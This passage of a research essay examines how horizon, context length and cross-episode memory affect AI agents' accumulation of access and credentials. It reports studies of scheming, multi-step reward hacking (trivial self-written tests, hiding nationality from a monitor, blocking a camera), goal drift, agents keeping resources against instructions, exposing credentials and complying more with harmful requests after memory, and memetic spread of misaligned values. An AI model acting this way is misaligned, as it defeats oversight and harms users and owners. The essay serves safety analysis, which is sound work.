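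Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He objects that the earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, namely a discounted sum of rewards collected over time. His own version uses decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome, and it compares positions by the range of outcome probabilities the agent could bring about from each. The results depend on how one position's options relate to another's:

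- If position A offers everything B offers and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B, though not certain to.
- If A extends B's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost surely choose A. It will even accept a small risk to get there.
- If A has more options than B but they are different options, the agent is at least as likely to choose A. Tarsney gives a case where it is no more likely.

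A free token belongs in the first group, since an agent that has one can leave it unused. So does free information, because an agent can learn something and still act as it would have without it. A token that costs 20 units does not, because an agent that buys it can no longer finish the task with those 20 units unspent. Neither buying nor declining leaves the agent with all the options the other would, so whether it buys the token depends on its goals and on how many steps remain in which to use it.

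Tarsney expects nearly all real choices to involve trade-offs like this. He also argues that any measure of power that most goals would favor leaves some pairs of options unranked, which limits how well we can predict power-seeking without knowing an agent's goals. He thinks such predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent deciding whether to keep a database password is far from having that chance.

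### Goals that end with the episode

For a trained model, it is more useful to ask which consequences it has learned to pursue. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A model whose only goal is a high score in the current episode might cheat to get it, but power after the episode would not serve that goal, so a schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode.

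Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit people would naturally pick, such as one game or one repair job. The incentivized episode is, roughly, the stretch of time over which training rewards the model for the consequences of its actions. The two can differ, as when a developer trains a model on separate repair jobs but scores each job partly by how well the next one goes. The model then has an incentive to prepare for the next job, even though the log lists the jobs as separate episodes.

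He also considers two ways a model might come to have goals that reach beyond the episode. The model might develop them for reasons unrelated to how training works, or training might favor them because a model that wants something after the episode has a reason to score well during it. Neither way requires long training episodes.

Whether an agent's goal extends beyond the current episode makes a large difference to its incentive to keep control after a task ends. Suppose an agent has a database token and the task ends in two steps. If the agent's goal covers only this task, the token is useful for at most two more steps, so the agent has no reason to hide a copy. It also has no reason to hand the token back, since cleaning up takes effort and does nothing for its goal.

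### When a short horizon leaks

Setting the discount factor to zero should produce an agent that never invests in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether it does. Their agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where its opponent was its own previous choice:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
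|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the reward at the next step by one unit. This is a small version of giving up reward now to gain access that is useful later. An agent should cooperate if it gives the next step more than half the weight of the present one, and should always defect if its discount factor is zero. Krueger and colleagues counted the agent as failing if it cooperated more often than it defected.

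Learners trained in the ordinary way with a discount factor of zero almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations then often failed, even though the rewards were the same. When the method compared scores, a learner that had been cooperating was benefiting from its earlier choices, so the method tended to keep and copy it.

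Part of the explanation is that the outer selection process worked over a longer period than the training inside it. With a different outer method, which summed rewards over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. But a short horizon could fail to prevent cooperation even without an outer process. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last choice will usually get good rewards when it cooperates, and Q-learning wrongly treated that correlation as a benefit of cooperating now.

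As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation down to near its original level in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with small populations. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news-recommendation system, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further.

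These experiments were very small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's entire policy was one number, and cooperating with itself is not power-seeking. But the experiments do show that a trained agent can act as if it is planning further ahead than the discount factor in its training script suggests. Anyone assessing the horizon of a training process should also check how developers choose which models to keep, and whether changes to the environment in one episode carry over to the next.

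### Shortening the horizon on purpose

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses a short training horizon as a safety measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over the rest of the episode. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can predict an action's consequences but must not use what actually happened afterwards.

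In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. It earned a reward if the tests were correct and another if the code passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had kept separate. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward and wrote much better code.

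Writing the tests gave the model control over how its later work would be judged. This control was useful only at the second step, so a model trained one step at a time got no credit for acquiring it. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training also produced such strategies in two other settings, while MONA did not. In one, a model reviewing loan applications learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its notes in a way that a monitor would not catch. In the other, an agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

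"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that an agent trained in the ordinary way could gain by controlling any state or reward from its current action until the end of the episode. It also proves that a MONA agent could gain only by controlling the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Such an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, but training gives it no incentive to set something up for later.

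An agent trained with MONA can still learn long plans, such as getting a database login before starting a long job, but an overseer, either a person or another model, has to see the value of the login in advance. MONA can't prevent harmful actions that pay off immediately or that come from a character the model picked up elsewhere in training. If the overseer's approval depends on how things turned out, multi-step strategies can return. The agent may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training today's systems with MONA, because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

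### Is a week long enough?

Developers now train models on much longer tasks than these. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he thinks it plausible that developers will accidentally train models to deceive them. But he doesn't expect them to run reinforcement learning on year-long tasks, and suggests "a week or a month at most". His interviewer, Wiblin, puts the limit at a week in his written summary.

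Shah expects that, by default, a model trained this way will learn to take whatever opportunities raise its score by the end of that period. He argues that wanting to take over the world only makes sense for an agent with much longer-term goals. He doesn't rule out that deception learned on short tasks could generalize to long-term goals, but he thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect it.

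The argument is persuasive about ambitions that take years, but much less so about ordinary control. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 10,080 steps in a week. Using the figures from the opening calculation, access to the database breaks even after 25 minutes and yields a net 10,055 units by the end of the week, if the agent doesn't discount. An agent trained on week-long tasks therefore has plenty of time to benefit from finding credentials, setting up helpful processes or weakening a check that keeps slowing it down, even if it doesn't care what happens after the week ends. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues supports this reply, since under ordinary training the agent can benefit from control during every remaining step of the episode, however many there are.

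Shah could accept most of this. He says in the same interview that goals like keeping your options open are a good idea for almost any agent, aligned or not. The disagreement is over how much this matters. Training in week-long episodes offers some reassurance about an agent that plans for years to disempower people, but very little about one that collects forty credentials within the week, especially when nobody revokes them afterwards.

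We can be less certain that the trained model's horizon stops at a week. Krueger and colleagues' results give one reason for doubt, since selection between training runs can reward effects that no single run rewards. But starting every training episode in a fresh copy of the environment gives some of the protection of moving learners between environments, because nothing the agent leaves behind can help it in the next episode.

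The experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues changed what training rewarded, but did not change how long an already trained language agent ran. The language-model tasks in the MONA paper had only two steps. A more direct test would offer one trained model the same optional access, requiring the same effort to acquire, with either 10 or 1,000 steps of work left. Context, memory and starting permissions would have to stay the same. If the break-even reasoning describes the model's behavior, the model should acquire access that takes a lot of effort much more often when it has 1,000 steps left, but the difference should nearly disappear when access takes no effort.

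## Does a longer context give an agent more control?

An agent with good reason to acquire access can still fail to get it if it can't retain the information it finds. Suppose it reads a password on one page and has to type it on another. If the first page has dropped out of the context by the time the login form appears, the agent no longer has the password. It can go back and reread the password, but it will have lost it again by the time it returns to the form.

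Many routes to access have more steps than this. For example, an agent might find a server's name in an error message, an account name in a file on that server, and the account's password in an old email. The agent has to keep each discovery until it can be combined with the next. If its context is long, it can leave the text there. Otherwise it has to restate the discovery in its own output or save it to a file.

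Once the agent has gained access, it also has to know that it still has that access and what it was using it for, and it should keep to any limits its owner has set. A longer context could help with all of this, but it also contains more that can distract or mislead the agent.

### Carrying a password to the login form

Song and colleagues tested the simple case on WebArena's shop administration site. The benchmark normally logs agents in automatically. The researchers turned this off, so an agent had to open a page of usernames and passwords and log in through the form before it could start the site's ordinary tasks.

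| Agent | Previous steps in context | Runs with a successful login |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 137 of 182 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 0 of 182 |

These agents wrote out their reasoning before every action, which may explain why one previous step was enough. Opening the form, typing the username and typing the password are separate steps, but if the previous step included that reasoning, as it did in the paper's game experiments, GPT-4o could pass the password along by restating it each time.

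GPT-4o needed the previous step to log in, but having that step didn't help GPT-4o-mini, so the task required both memory and capability. We can't tell from the results what GPT-4o-mini was missing. It may have failed to restate the password or never opened the right page. Song and colleagues also didn't test whether a longer history would have helped it.

There were only 20 runs without memory, but the difference is too large to be luck. If GPT-4o had the same 75% success rate without memory as with it, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a trillion. However, 20 runs are too few to tell whether GPT-4o never succeeds without memory or occasionally does. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time would still fail all 20 runs about one time in eight.

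EELMA, the empowerment estimator, also detected the login. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, compared with −0.112 bits for an invalid one. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a username doesn't give access without the password.

This experiment tested what the agents were able to do. They had to log in to do their tasks, and their instructions told them where to find the passwords, so the experiment provides no evidence that an agent with more context would go looking for passwords it didn't need.

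### From zero to three previous steps

Song and colleagues also varied the context in two games, giving agents their own responses from the last zero to three steps. In the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, effective empowerment rose from about 0.3 bits with no previous steps to about 0.4 with three. It also rose, though less clearly, in Gridworld on a 4-by-4 grid with six movable boxes, but the paper gives no figures for that increase. Average reward rose along with empowerment.

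In both games, though, the prompt always includes the goal and the position of every disk or box, so an agent with no history has all the information it needs to choose a good move. Seeing its earlier responses might help it stick to a plan or avoid undoing its last move, which is a different benefit from preserving a password.

A rise of 0.1 bits is also not much bigger than the gap between EELMA's estimate and the directly calculated value for this game. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi and from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld, a larger effect than removing the history had.

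Phone-operating agents also need some record of what they have just seen. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) reports that they became essentially unusable without short-term memory.

These results all concern very short contexts. In the WebArena experiments, each page took up at most 4,096 tokens. *You don't need long context* (2026) calls a context long when it approaches a significant fraction of current leading models' window, which it puts at about 256,000 tokens or more, enough for about 60 such pages. The login result shows that an agent needs some minimum context, but nearly every agent in use today has far more than that.

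### Adding context to an agent that has plenty

*EdgeBench* (2026) comes closest to a clean test at current lengths. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token context and with a 1-million-token context on the same 42 tasks for up to 12 hours, using the same harness and the same kind of workspace. The version with the longer context scored higher at every checkpoint, leading by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve.

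Five times as much context produced a real but modest gain. The gain was probably modest because the 200,000-token agent could also store information outside its context. Its harness provided files, progress notes and compaction, so the agent might still find in a file what had dropped out of its context. An agent that has found a credential could likewise save the credential's location in one line, and after that the length of the context would matter much less.

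*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also found higher scores with larger context windows in its coding experiments, which allowed 480 seconds for each of 169 tasks. But the researchers tested the window sizes one after another, and they warn that something else may have changed between runs.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied how much history an agent could see while it performed the same number of operations. In one task, for example, the agent tracked several account balances through a series of updates. Success fell as the number of operations grew from 2 to 32. With the full history in view, each doubling reduced the odds of success by about 36%. When the agent saw only recent history and a carried-over state, each doubling cut the odds in half.

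Mittal concludes that agents fail on long tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context, and warns that trimming the context is likely to backfire. The warning is better supported than the conclusion about steps, because the agents evidently needed something that the trimming removed. But 32 short operations don't come close to filling a modern context, so the experiment can't rule out that context length causes problems at several hundred thousand tokens. The tasks were also artificial, and most of the models were old.

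The comparison left out the task that most resembles searching for a credential, in which the agent followed a hidden chain and had to inspect each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two or four links but only 13% of the time on chains of sixteen, even with its full history available. A model like that would rarely reach the access at the end of a long trail.

*EdgeBench* and Mittal both scored task success. Neither recorded which credentials, permissions or processes the agents had at the end, so the effect on accumulated control is inferred from the effect on competence.

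### Less context can mean more actions

An agent with a smaller context can take more actions. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, added a window that limited how much the agent kept in its context. The 95th percentile of context length fell from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000, while the average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9. The agent was not administering a server, but an agent that makes nearly twice as many calls generally has more chances to come across a password or start a process.

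Agents can also take more actions because they have forgotten what they did. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a command line, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the context failed. This left the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30.

Repetition like this could increase what an agent leaves behind without making it better at its job. If the agent in the nightly-report example forgot that it had already scheduled a job, it might schedule a second one and then have two standing processes but know about only one.

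### When more context makes an agent worse

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. An agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings over up to 2,000 messages. Its score was its net worth at the end. The benchmark is unusually relevant here because money is a resource the agent can accumulate and use later.

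Most runs showed the agent the last 30,000 tokens of its history, which Backlund and Petersson call its memory. They also ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger amounts. In every run, the agent could also save information in a scratchpad and two databases.

I would not put much weight on the ranking of these three sizes.

Each size had only five runs, and results on this benchmark vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs averaged $2,218, but the worst ended with $476, less than it started with.

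Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's context filled up and when the agent broke down. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model thought a delivery had arrived before it had, couldn't stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. A full context doesn't explain a failure like this. Once an agent makes a mistake, the mistake is in its context, and later decisions can build on it.

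An agent can fail the same task with too little context or too much. In a case study in *SCALECUA* (2026), an agent had to save several open web articles as PDFs named after their titles. The researchers varied how much recent visual history the agent could see and ran it eight times at each setting. It succeeded seven times with a window of 5 and five times with a window of 3, but never with 1, 8 or 15. With a window of 1, it saved the files but did not rename them. With 8 or more, it got stuck repeating actions. The study tested one small model on one task, so the best window for another agent could be very different.

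Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, gave agents simulated worlds with hidden rules to discover by experiment. When they increased the number of rules in one world from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the maximum to 5.6%. They attribute the drop to the length of the task, since the agent needed many more tool calls. But extra rules also make each observation harder to interpret, which may explain part of the drop.

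When GLM-4.5 had more steps under the same rules, its score in the same world peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and dropped to 6.6 with 150. In a simulated genetics laboratory, it did best with only 25 steps. Working for longer didn't reliably help the agent learn more about its surroundings.

Luo and colleagues think part of the problem is "in-context locking", where an agent gets stuck on its early assumptions. Their statistical evidence is that the model's word choice became more predictable as a run went on. This is weak, because an agent that was correctly working out the rules might also become more predictable. Their remedy is more persuasive. When the context was nearly full, they cleared everything except the system prompt and had the agent reread its own notes. They report that the agent made better use of additional steps this way than when its history was left to accumulate.

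### Keeping to the limits

An agent that gets worse at its task may also get worse at following restrictions. Researchers have studied this as goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one test, the system prompt told the agent to minimize carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first for a temporary phase. After that phase, the agent had to sell its high-emission shares and return to minimizing emissions.

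All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, but the amount varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens.

The agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones. Almost all the shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought were appropriate, but it held on to more of the old ones as the temporary phase got longer. These agents kept resources they had acquired for a temporary purpose, despite an explicit instruction to give them up. An agent that kept a database token after finishing the job it was for would make a similar mistake.

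Arike and colleagues tested whether the amount of text alone caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in almost every case. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these responses. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant and they call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, 90,000 tokens of documentation would be less of a problem than the same length of the agent doing something it should now stop doing.

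Newer models are more robust to goal drift, except when they take over from a model that has already drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested several 2025 models over 30 steps in which messages from stakeholders and news reports pressed them to abandon their goal. The models showed almost no drift. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After a long temporary phase, most of the other models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but again failed to sell the old shares.

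Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal, while the version of Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. So an owner who adds a restriction during a long run can't assume it will override the behavior already in the context.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem in the company's own models, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After pausing internal access to a long-running model, OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better, and the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, and long runs involve more steps as well as more text, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of context length. But it suggests that developers can reduce this kind of forgetting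 through training, without changing the context size.

### Access and restrictions are stored in different places

Suppose the user in the nightly-report example tells the agent to use the database token only for the sales report. The token is stored in a file, but the restriction exists only in the context, so compaction can remove the restriction while the token still works.

A longer context would postpone that loss and give the agent more room to keep track of what it has found. The agent could therefore become both more capable of using the token and more likely to use it as instructed. But if it had already used the token for other jobs, the longer context would also preserve those examples, and the drift experiments suggest that the agent might follow them.

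Shortening the context wouldn't take the token away. If the owner needs the limit to hold, the database has to enforce it, for example by limiting the token to read access on the sales tables.

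## What does memory carried between episodes add?

A note in persistent memory often just saves an agent a search, as the note about the database token did. But if the search would succeed in only one episode out of fifty, the note makes the discovery available in every later episode. Notes can also change how the agent behaves, because many contain advice about what worked before and what is allowed.

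### From a discovery to an action

Ding and colleagues trace a memory item through six stages: the agent's software observes, writes, validates, organizes, retrieves and acts. In our example, the agent observes the token's file and writes a note such as "The sales database token is in report.conf. Maria said to use it for the sales report until the new account is ready." Most systems choose what to write by how important it seems or how well it compresses, and don't record who permitted its use.

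The next stage, validation, should check the note's source and permission, but Ding and colleagues call it the missing gate. Only 87 of the 435 works they coded touch on it, mostly in passing, while 269 deal with retrieval.

Organizing often includes consolidation, in which a language model merges and shortens what the agent has stored. The model might reduce the note to "The sales database token is in report.conf." The shorter note is accurate, but it leaves out Maria, the purpose and the time limit.

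Many systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the current request. When a user asks to rename a column in the sales report, the system retrieves the note because it mentions sales, and the agent reads it and logs in. Ding and colleagues found that benchmarks generally check whether a system retrieves the right content, but not whether the person asking is entitled to it.

### Three items

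Suppose the agent needs an address, an account name and a password to log in to a server, and has a one-in-five chance of finding each of them in any episode. Each find is independent of the others, the items don't change, and the agent can log in during any episode in which it has all three.

Without memory, the agent has to find all three in the same episode. The probability of this is 0.2³ = 0.008, so access takes 125 episodes on average.

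With a memory that keeps every item, the probability of having a particular item after n episodes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the probability of having all three is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)³. Adding up the probabilities that the agent is still waiting after 0, 1, 2, … episodes gives the average wait:

3/0.2 − 3/0.36 + 1/0.488 ≈ 8.7 episodes

The difference is even larger after the first login. Over 100 episodes, the agent without memory has access in 0.8 episodes on average, while the agent with memory has access in about 92.

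Real memories are less reliable. Items can expire, for example when someone changes a password, and the agent then has to find the replacement, which it again does with probability 0.2. Retrieval can also miss a valid stored item in some episodes.

| Memory | Average wait for access |
|---|---|
| Keeps and recalls every item | 8.7 episodes |
| Recalls each stored item in 80% of episodes | 9.2 |
| Recalls each stored item in 50% of episodes | 11.5 |
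| Each item has a 10% chance of expiring between episodes | 11.5 |
| Each item has a 20% chance of expiring between episodes | 15.2 |
| Each item has a 50% chance of expiring between episodes | 35.3 |
| No memory | 125 |

Failing to recall an item half the time hurts the agent no more than a 10% chance that the item expires, because the agent may still recall a missed item in a later episode. Even when half the items expire between episodes, the agent gets access more than three times as fast as it would without memory.

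How much memory helps depends on the assumptions. If all three items are in one file, the agent finds all of them or none, and the first login takes 5 episodes on average with or without memory. If each item leads to the next, and the agent can keep following the trail in each episode until it fails to find an item, the first login takes an average of 13 episodes with memory and still 125 without. Memory also matters less when the items are easy to find. If the probability of finding each item is 0.9, the average is 1.3 episodes with memory and 1.4 without.

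An agent could even assemble all three items while doing unrelated jobs, simply because it writes down whatever might be useful.

### When a report becomes a rule

Consolidation can also make a claim look more authoritative than it was. To test how often this happens, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations from 50 customer-service exchanges. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, such as "the user lives in Seattle". The user states it directly in the first, but in the second it comes only from a source that can't authorize acting on it, such as a third party's report or an assistant's suggestion that the user never accepted. A later task gives the agent an opportunity to act on the claim, for instance by updating the user's profile, which is required in the first version and prohibited in the second.

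Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of consolidation instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorized claims were stored as if the user had said or decided them. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 claims.

On average, consolidation dropped 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, upgraded 17.8% and kept 8.2% with their status intact. About two-thirds of the surviving claims had therefore been upgraded. Telling the models to keep the claim raised the upgrade rate to 55.8%. Telling them also to preserve who said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it lowered the rate to 9.9%, with almost no loss of retention.

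The researchers then gave agents notes with the source removed. The agents took the action 50.3% of the time when it was prohibited and 49.4% of the time when it was required, so they effectively could not tell the two cases apart. Mentioning the source in the note's wording lowered the rate of prohibited actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a correct label for what the note could authorize lowered it to 5.8%, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the prohibited action a third of the time.

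In a full run from conversation to action, labels assigned by a model reduced prohibited actions from 59 out of 350 to none, and the agent completed just as many legitimate tasks. This is encouraging, but the labels followed a simple rule that only users can authorize anything. In a company, the user may be an analyst who has no right to approve the use of a production token, and a model following this rule would still label the analyst's instruction as authorized.

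A false note can have a similar effect. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false memories, once in context, changed the later behavior of six models. These memories changed the agents' actions in 60–89% of tasks on a related subject and 6–17% of tasks on an unrelated one. In ordinary conversation, the ranges were 42–85% and 0–6%. Models mostly used the notes that looked relevant, which is also how they benefit from true notes.

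### Learning to be less careful

Remembering its own successful work can make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds on software-repair tasks and distill strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

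In another experiment, Shao and colleagues found that a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then got suddenly worse by round 60. They used only ten test queries at each check, so the exact timing doesn't mean much, but the logs show how the behavior changed. The agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

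They also wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had previously gone well. Leading models repeated the shortcut against the interests of users or their employers in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memory. The histories were designed to be misleading, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent. Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped only partly. In the coding experiment, it raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

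Adding strategies also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might weaken refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by replacing the remembered experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often two of their models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

| | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
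|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |

The experience came entirely from harmless tasks, yet it made all seven models less safe on all three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it describes how to complete tasks but hardly ever when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

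Part of the increase occurred because memory made the agents more competent. The researchers inspected cases where a safe response had become unsafe and found that, in some, the memory had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. Such cases made up 39% of these changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, but at most 17% for any model in the browser.

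These studies mostly measure whether agents obey harmful requests. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make more mistakes on ordinary requests as they store more harmless memories. Watching an agent over time can't answer this. When they ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. So they saved copies of the memory at different sizes and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy.

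In two simulated offices, memory-related violations eventually reached 30–50% of test requests when the office assistants' memory searched a long history by meaning, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% when it was limited to recent events. These rates are inflated because the researchers selected requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. Violations still trended upward when the earlier events were shuffled, which suggests that the amount stored mattered more than the order.

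Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran the experiment closest to accumulated control on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents can use a computer's files, command line and credentials. Each agent had a note it had written earlier about a workflow that exposed credentials. They surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Agents then exposed credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and none flagged the problem. The experiment had only 20 test workflows, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw correspond to two and six workflows.

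Exposing a credential gives control to other people before it gives any to the agent. But the test also counted credentials that the agent wrote into its workspace, where it could find them in a later episode with much less searching. None of these studies listed what the agents could access at the end, so they are better evidence of declining caution than of growing control.

### Can memory change an agent's aims?

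Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that learning during deployment can change what an agent is effectively trying to do. An agent pursues its goals according to its beliefs about the world, so a new belief can redirect an old goal. Herd gives the example of a child who becomes vegetarian after realizing that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might conclude that some AIs are people and store that conclusion in memory. In later episodes, it would have the same trained values but apply them to those AIs as well.

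Herd expects developers to build agents that learn, because a worker who can't remember anything new is hard to employ. He doubts that developers could neatly block the lessons that change an agent's values while keeping the useful ones. His examples of memory changing an agent's values are anecdotes, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, and he calls this evidence noisy. He also thinks that reflection could make an agent's values more stable, which might be good or bad. In a comment under the post, he says that aligning the underlying model would still matter and that he doesn't think disaster is inevitable.

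Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a scenario in which a model behaves well almost all the time and its many instances, or running copies, share a long-term memory. One instance comes to dislike how its developer treats AIs and writes a note encouraging later instances to do something about it. Instances that read the note may adopt the aim and write more notes, until the initially rare disposition becomes common. Tests before deployment could miss this because the model would rarely or never have had the disposition at that point.

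An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on, while one that only wants to finish its task has no reason to write about aims. The argument relies on this difference. Sharing memory also helps with ordinary discoveries. In the three-item example, a memory shared by ten instances has a 71% chance of containing all three items after each instance has run one episode.

Skeptics reply that selection among text memories is much weaker than selection in training. Favoring a long-term aim would mean judging notes by their effects over months, which allows few rounds of selection. Judging them on short tasks allows many rounds but favors notes that help quickly. The weights also stay fixed, so a note has to change the behavior of the same model that training produced. If a much more intense search during training didn't make that model seek power, text notes probably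 won't either. On this view, memory is more likely to spread faults that developers have already seen in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

Almost nothing an agent does in a training episode lasts beyond it, while a deployed agent may be working on a project that its later instances will continue, which makes it more natural to think about what those instances will want. Separate deployments may also diverge, which gives more chances for one of them to go wrong. And a developer might work hard to prevent scheming in training but do nothing about it in deployment, which would make a clean training record less reassuring.

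I think the skeptics have the stronger argument about current agents. The changes researchers have documented are habits, like granting refunds or complying with requests, and the refund habit spread because it brought immediate rewards. Redwood Research itself calls the risk "currently speculative" and reports no clear concrete examples. The risk would be harder to dismiss if memories stopped being readable text, since neither people nor the model's original instances could then easily check what was spreading.

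### Memory that doesn't help

Many memory systems don't help agents much. Ding and colleagues review a study in which Asawa and colleagues built tasks with a hidden structure that only an agent with some form of memory could exploit. On these tasks, keeping recent history in the context beat several purpose-built memory systems. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model repeatedly consolidated an agent's notes, the notes helped at first but eventually made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory.

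The first result is weaker evidence against memory than it might seem, because recent history is also information carried forward. It suggests that a simple record can work better than an elaborate one. Recent history alone can't preserve old discoveries, though, because the agent loses access to anything it found earlier than the limit on how far back it can look.

The second result is a stronger reason to doubt that an agent with more memory will always be more capable. But both results concern overall performance, and access can depend on one exact line, which consolidation can lose. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, consolidation kept only 61.5% of the claims that users had stated directly. If the agent in the three-item example saved each find with that probability, and kept it permanently once saved, its average wait would rise from 8.7 episodes to 10.9. That is still far below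 125, so a memory that barely improves an agent's average performance could help it accumulate access.

### What deletion and rollback can undo

Deleting the note about the token may not remove the information from the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues warn that deletion often changes only one copy of a memory, so earlier summaries and the numerical representations that the system uses for searching may still contain the information. Some systems "forget" by ranking old notes lower, so the right query can still bring them back. Correcting a fact also doesn't correct the conclusions that the agent already drew from it.

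Restoring a saved copy of the whole memory is more thorough. A copy older than the note can't contain anything derived from it. But the agent also loses everything useful it has learned since the copy was made, and the owner has to know when the note first appeared.

Even complete deletion doesn't prevent rediscovery. If the agent in the three-item example knows all three items, it regains access after an average of 5 episodes when the owner erases one item and 8.7 when the owner erases all three. Redwood Research suggests deleting long-term memory periodically, keeping separate memories for different instances, and running some instances without any long-term memory. Wiping the memory after every fifth episode would raise the average wait for access to 15.2 episodes, and the agent would have to start over after each wipe.

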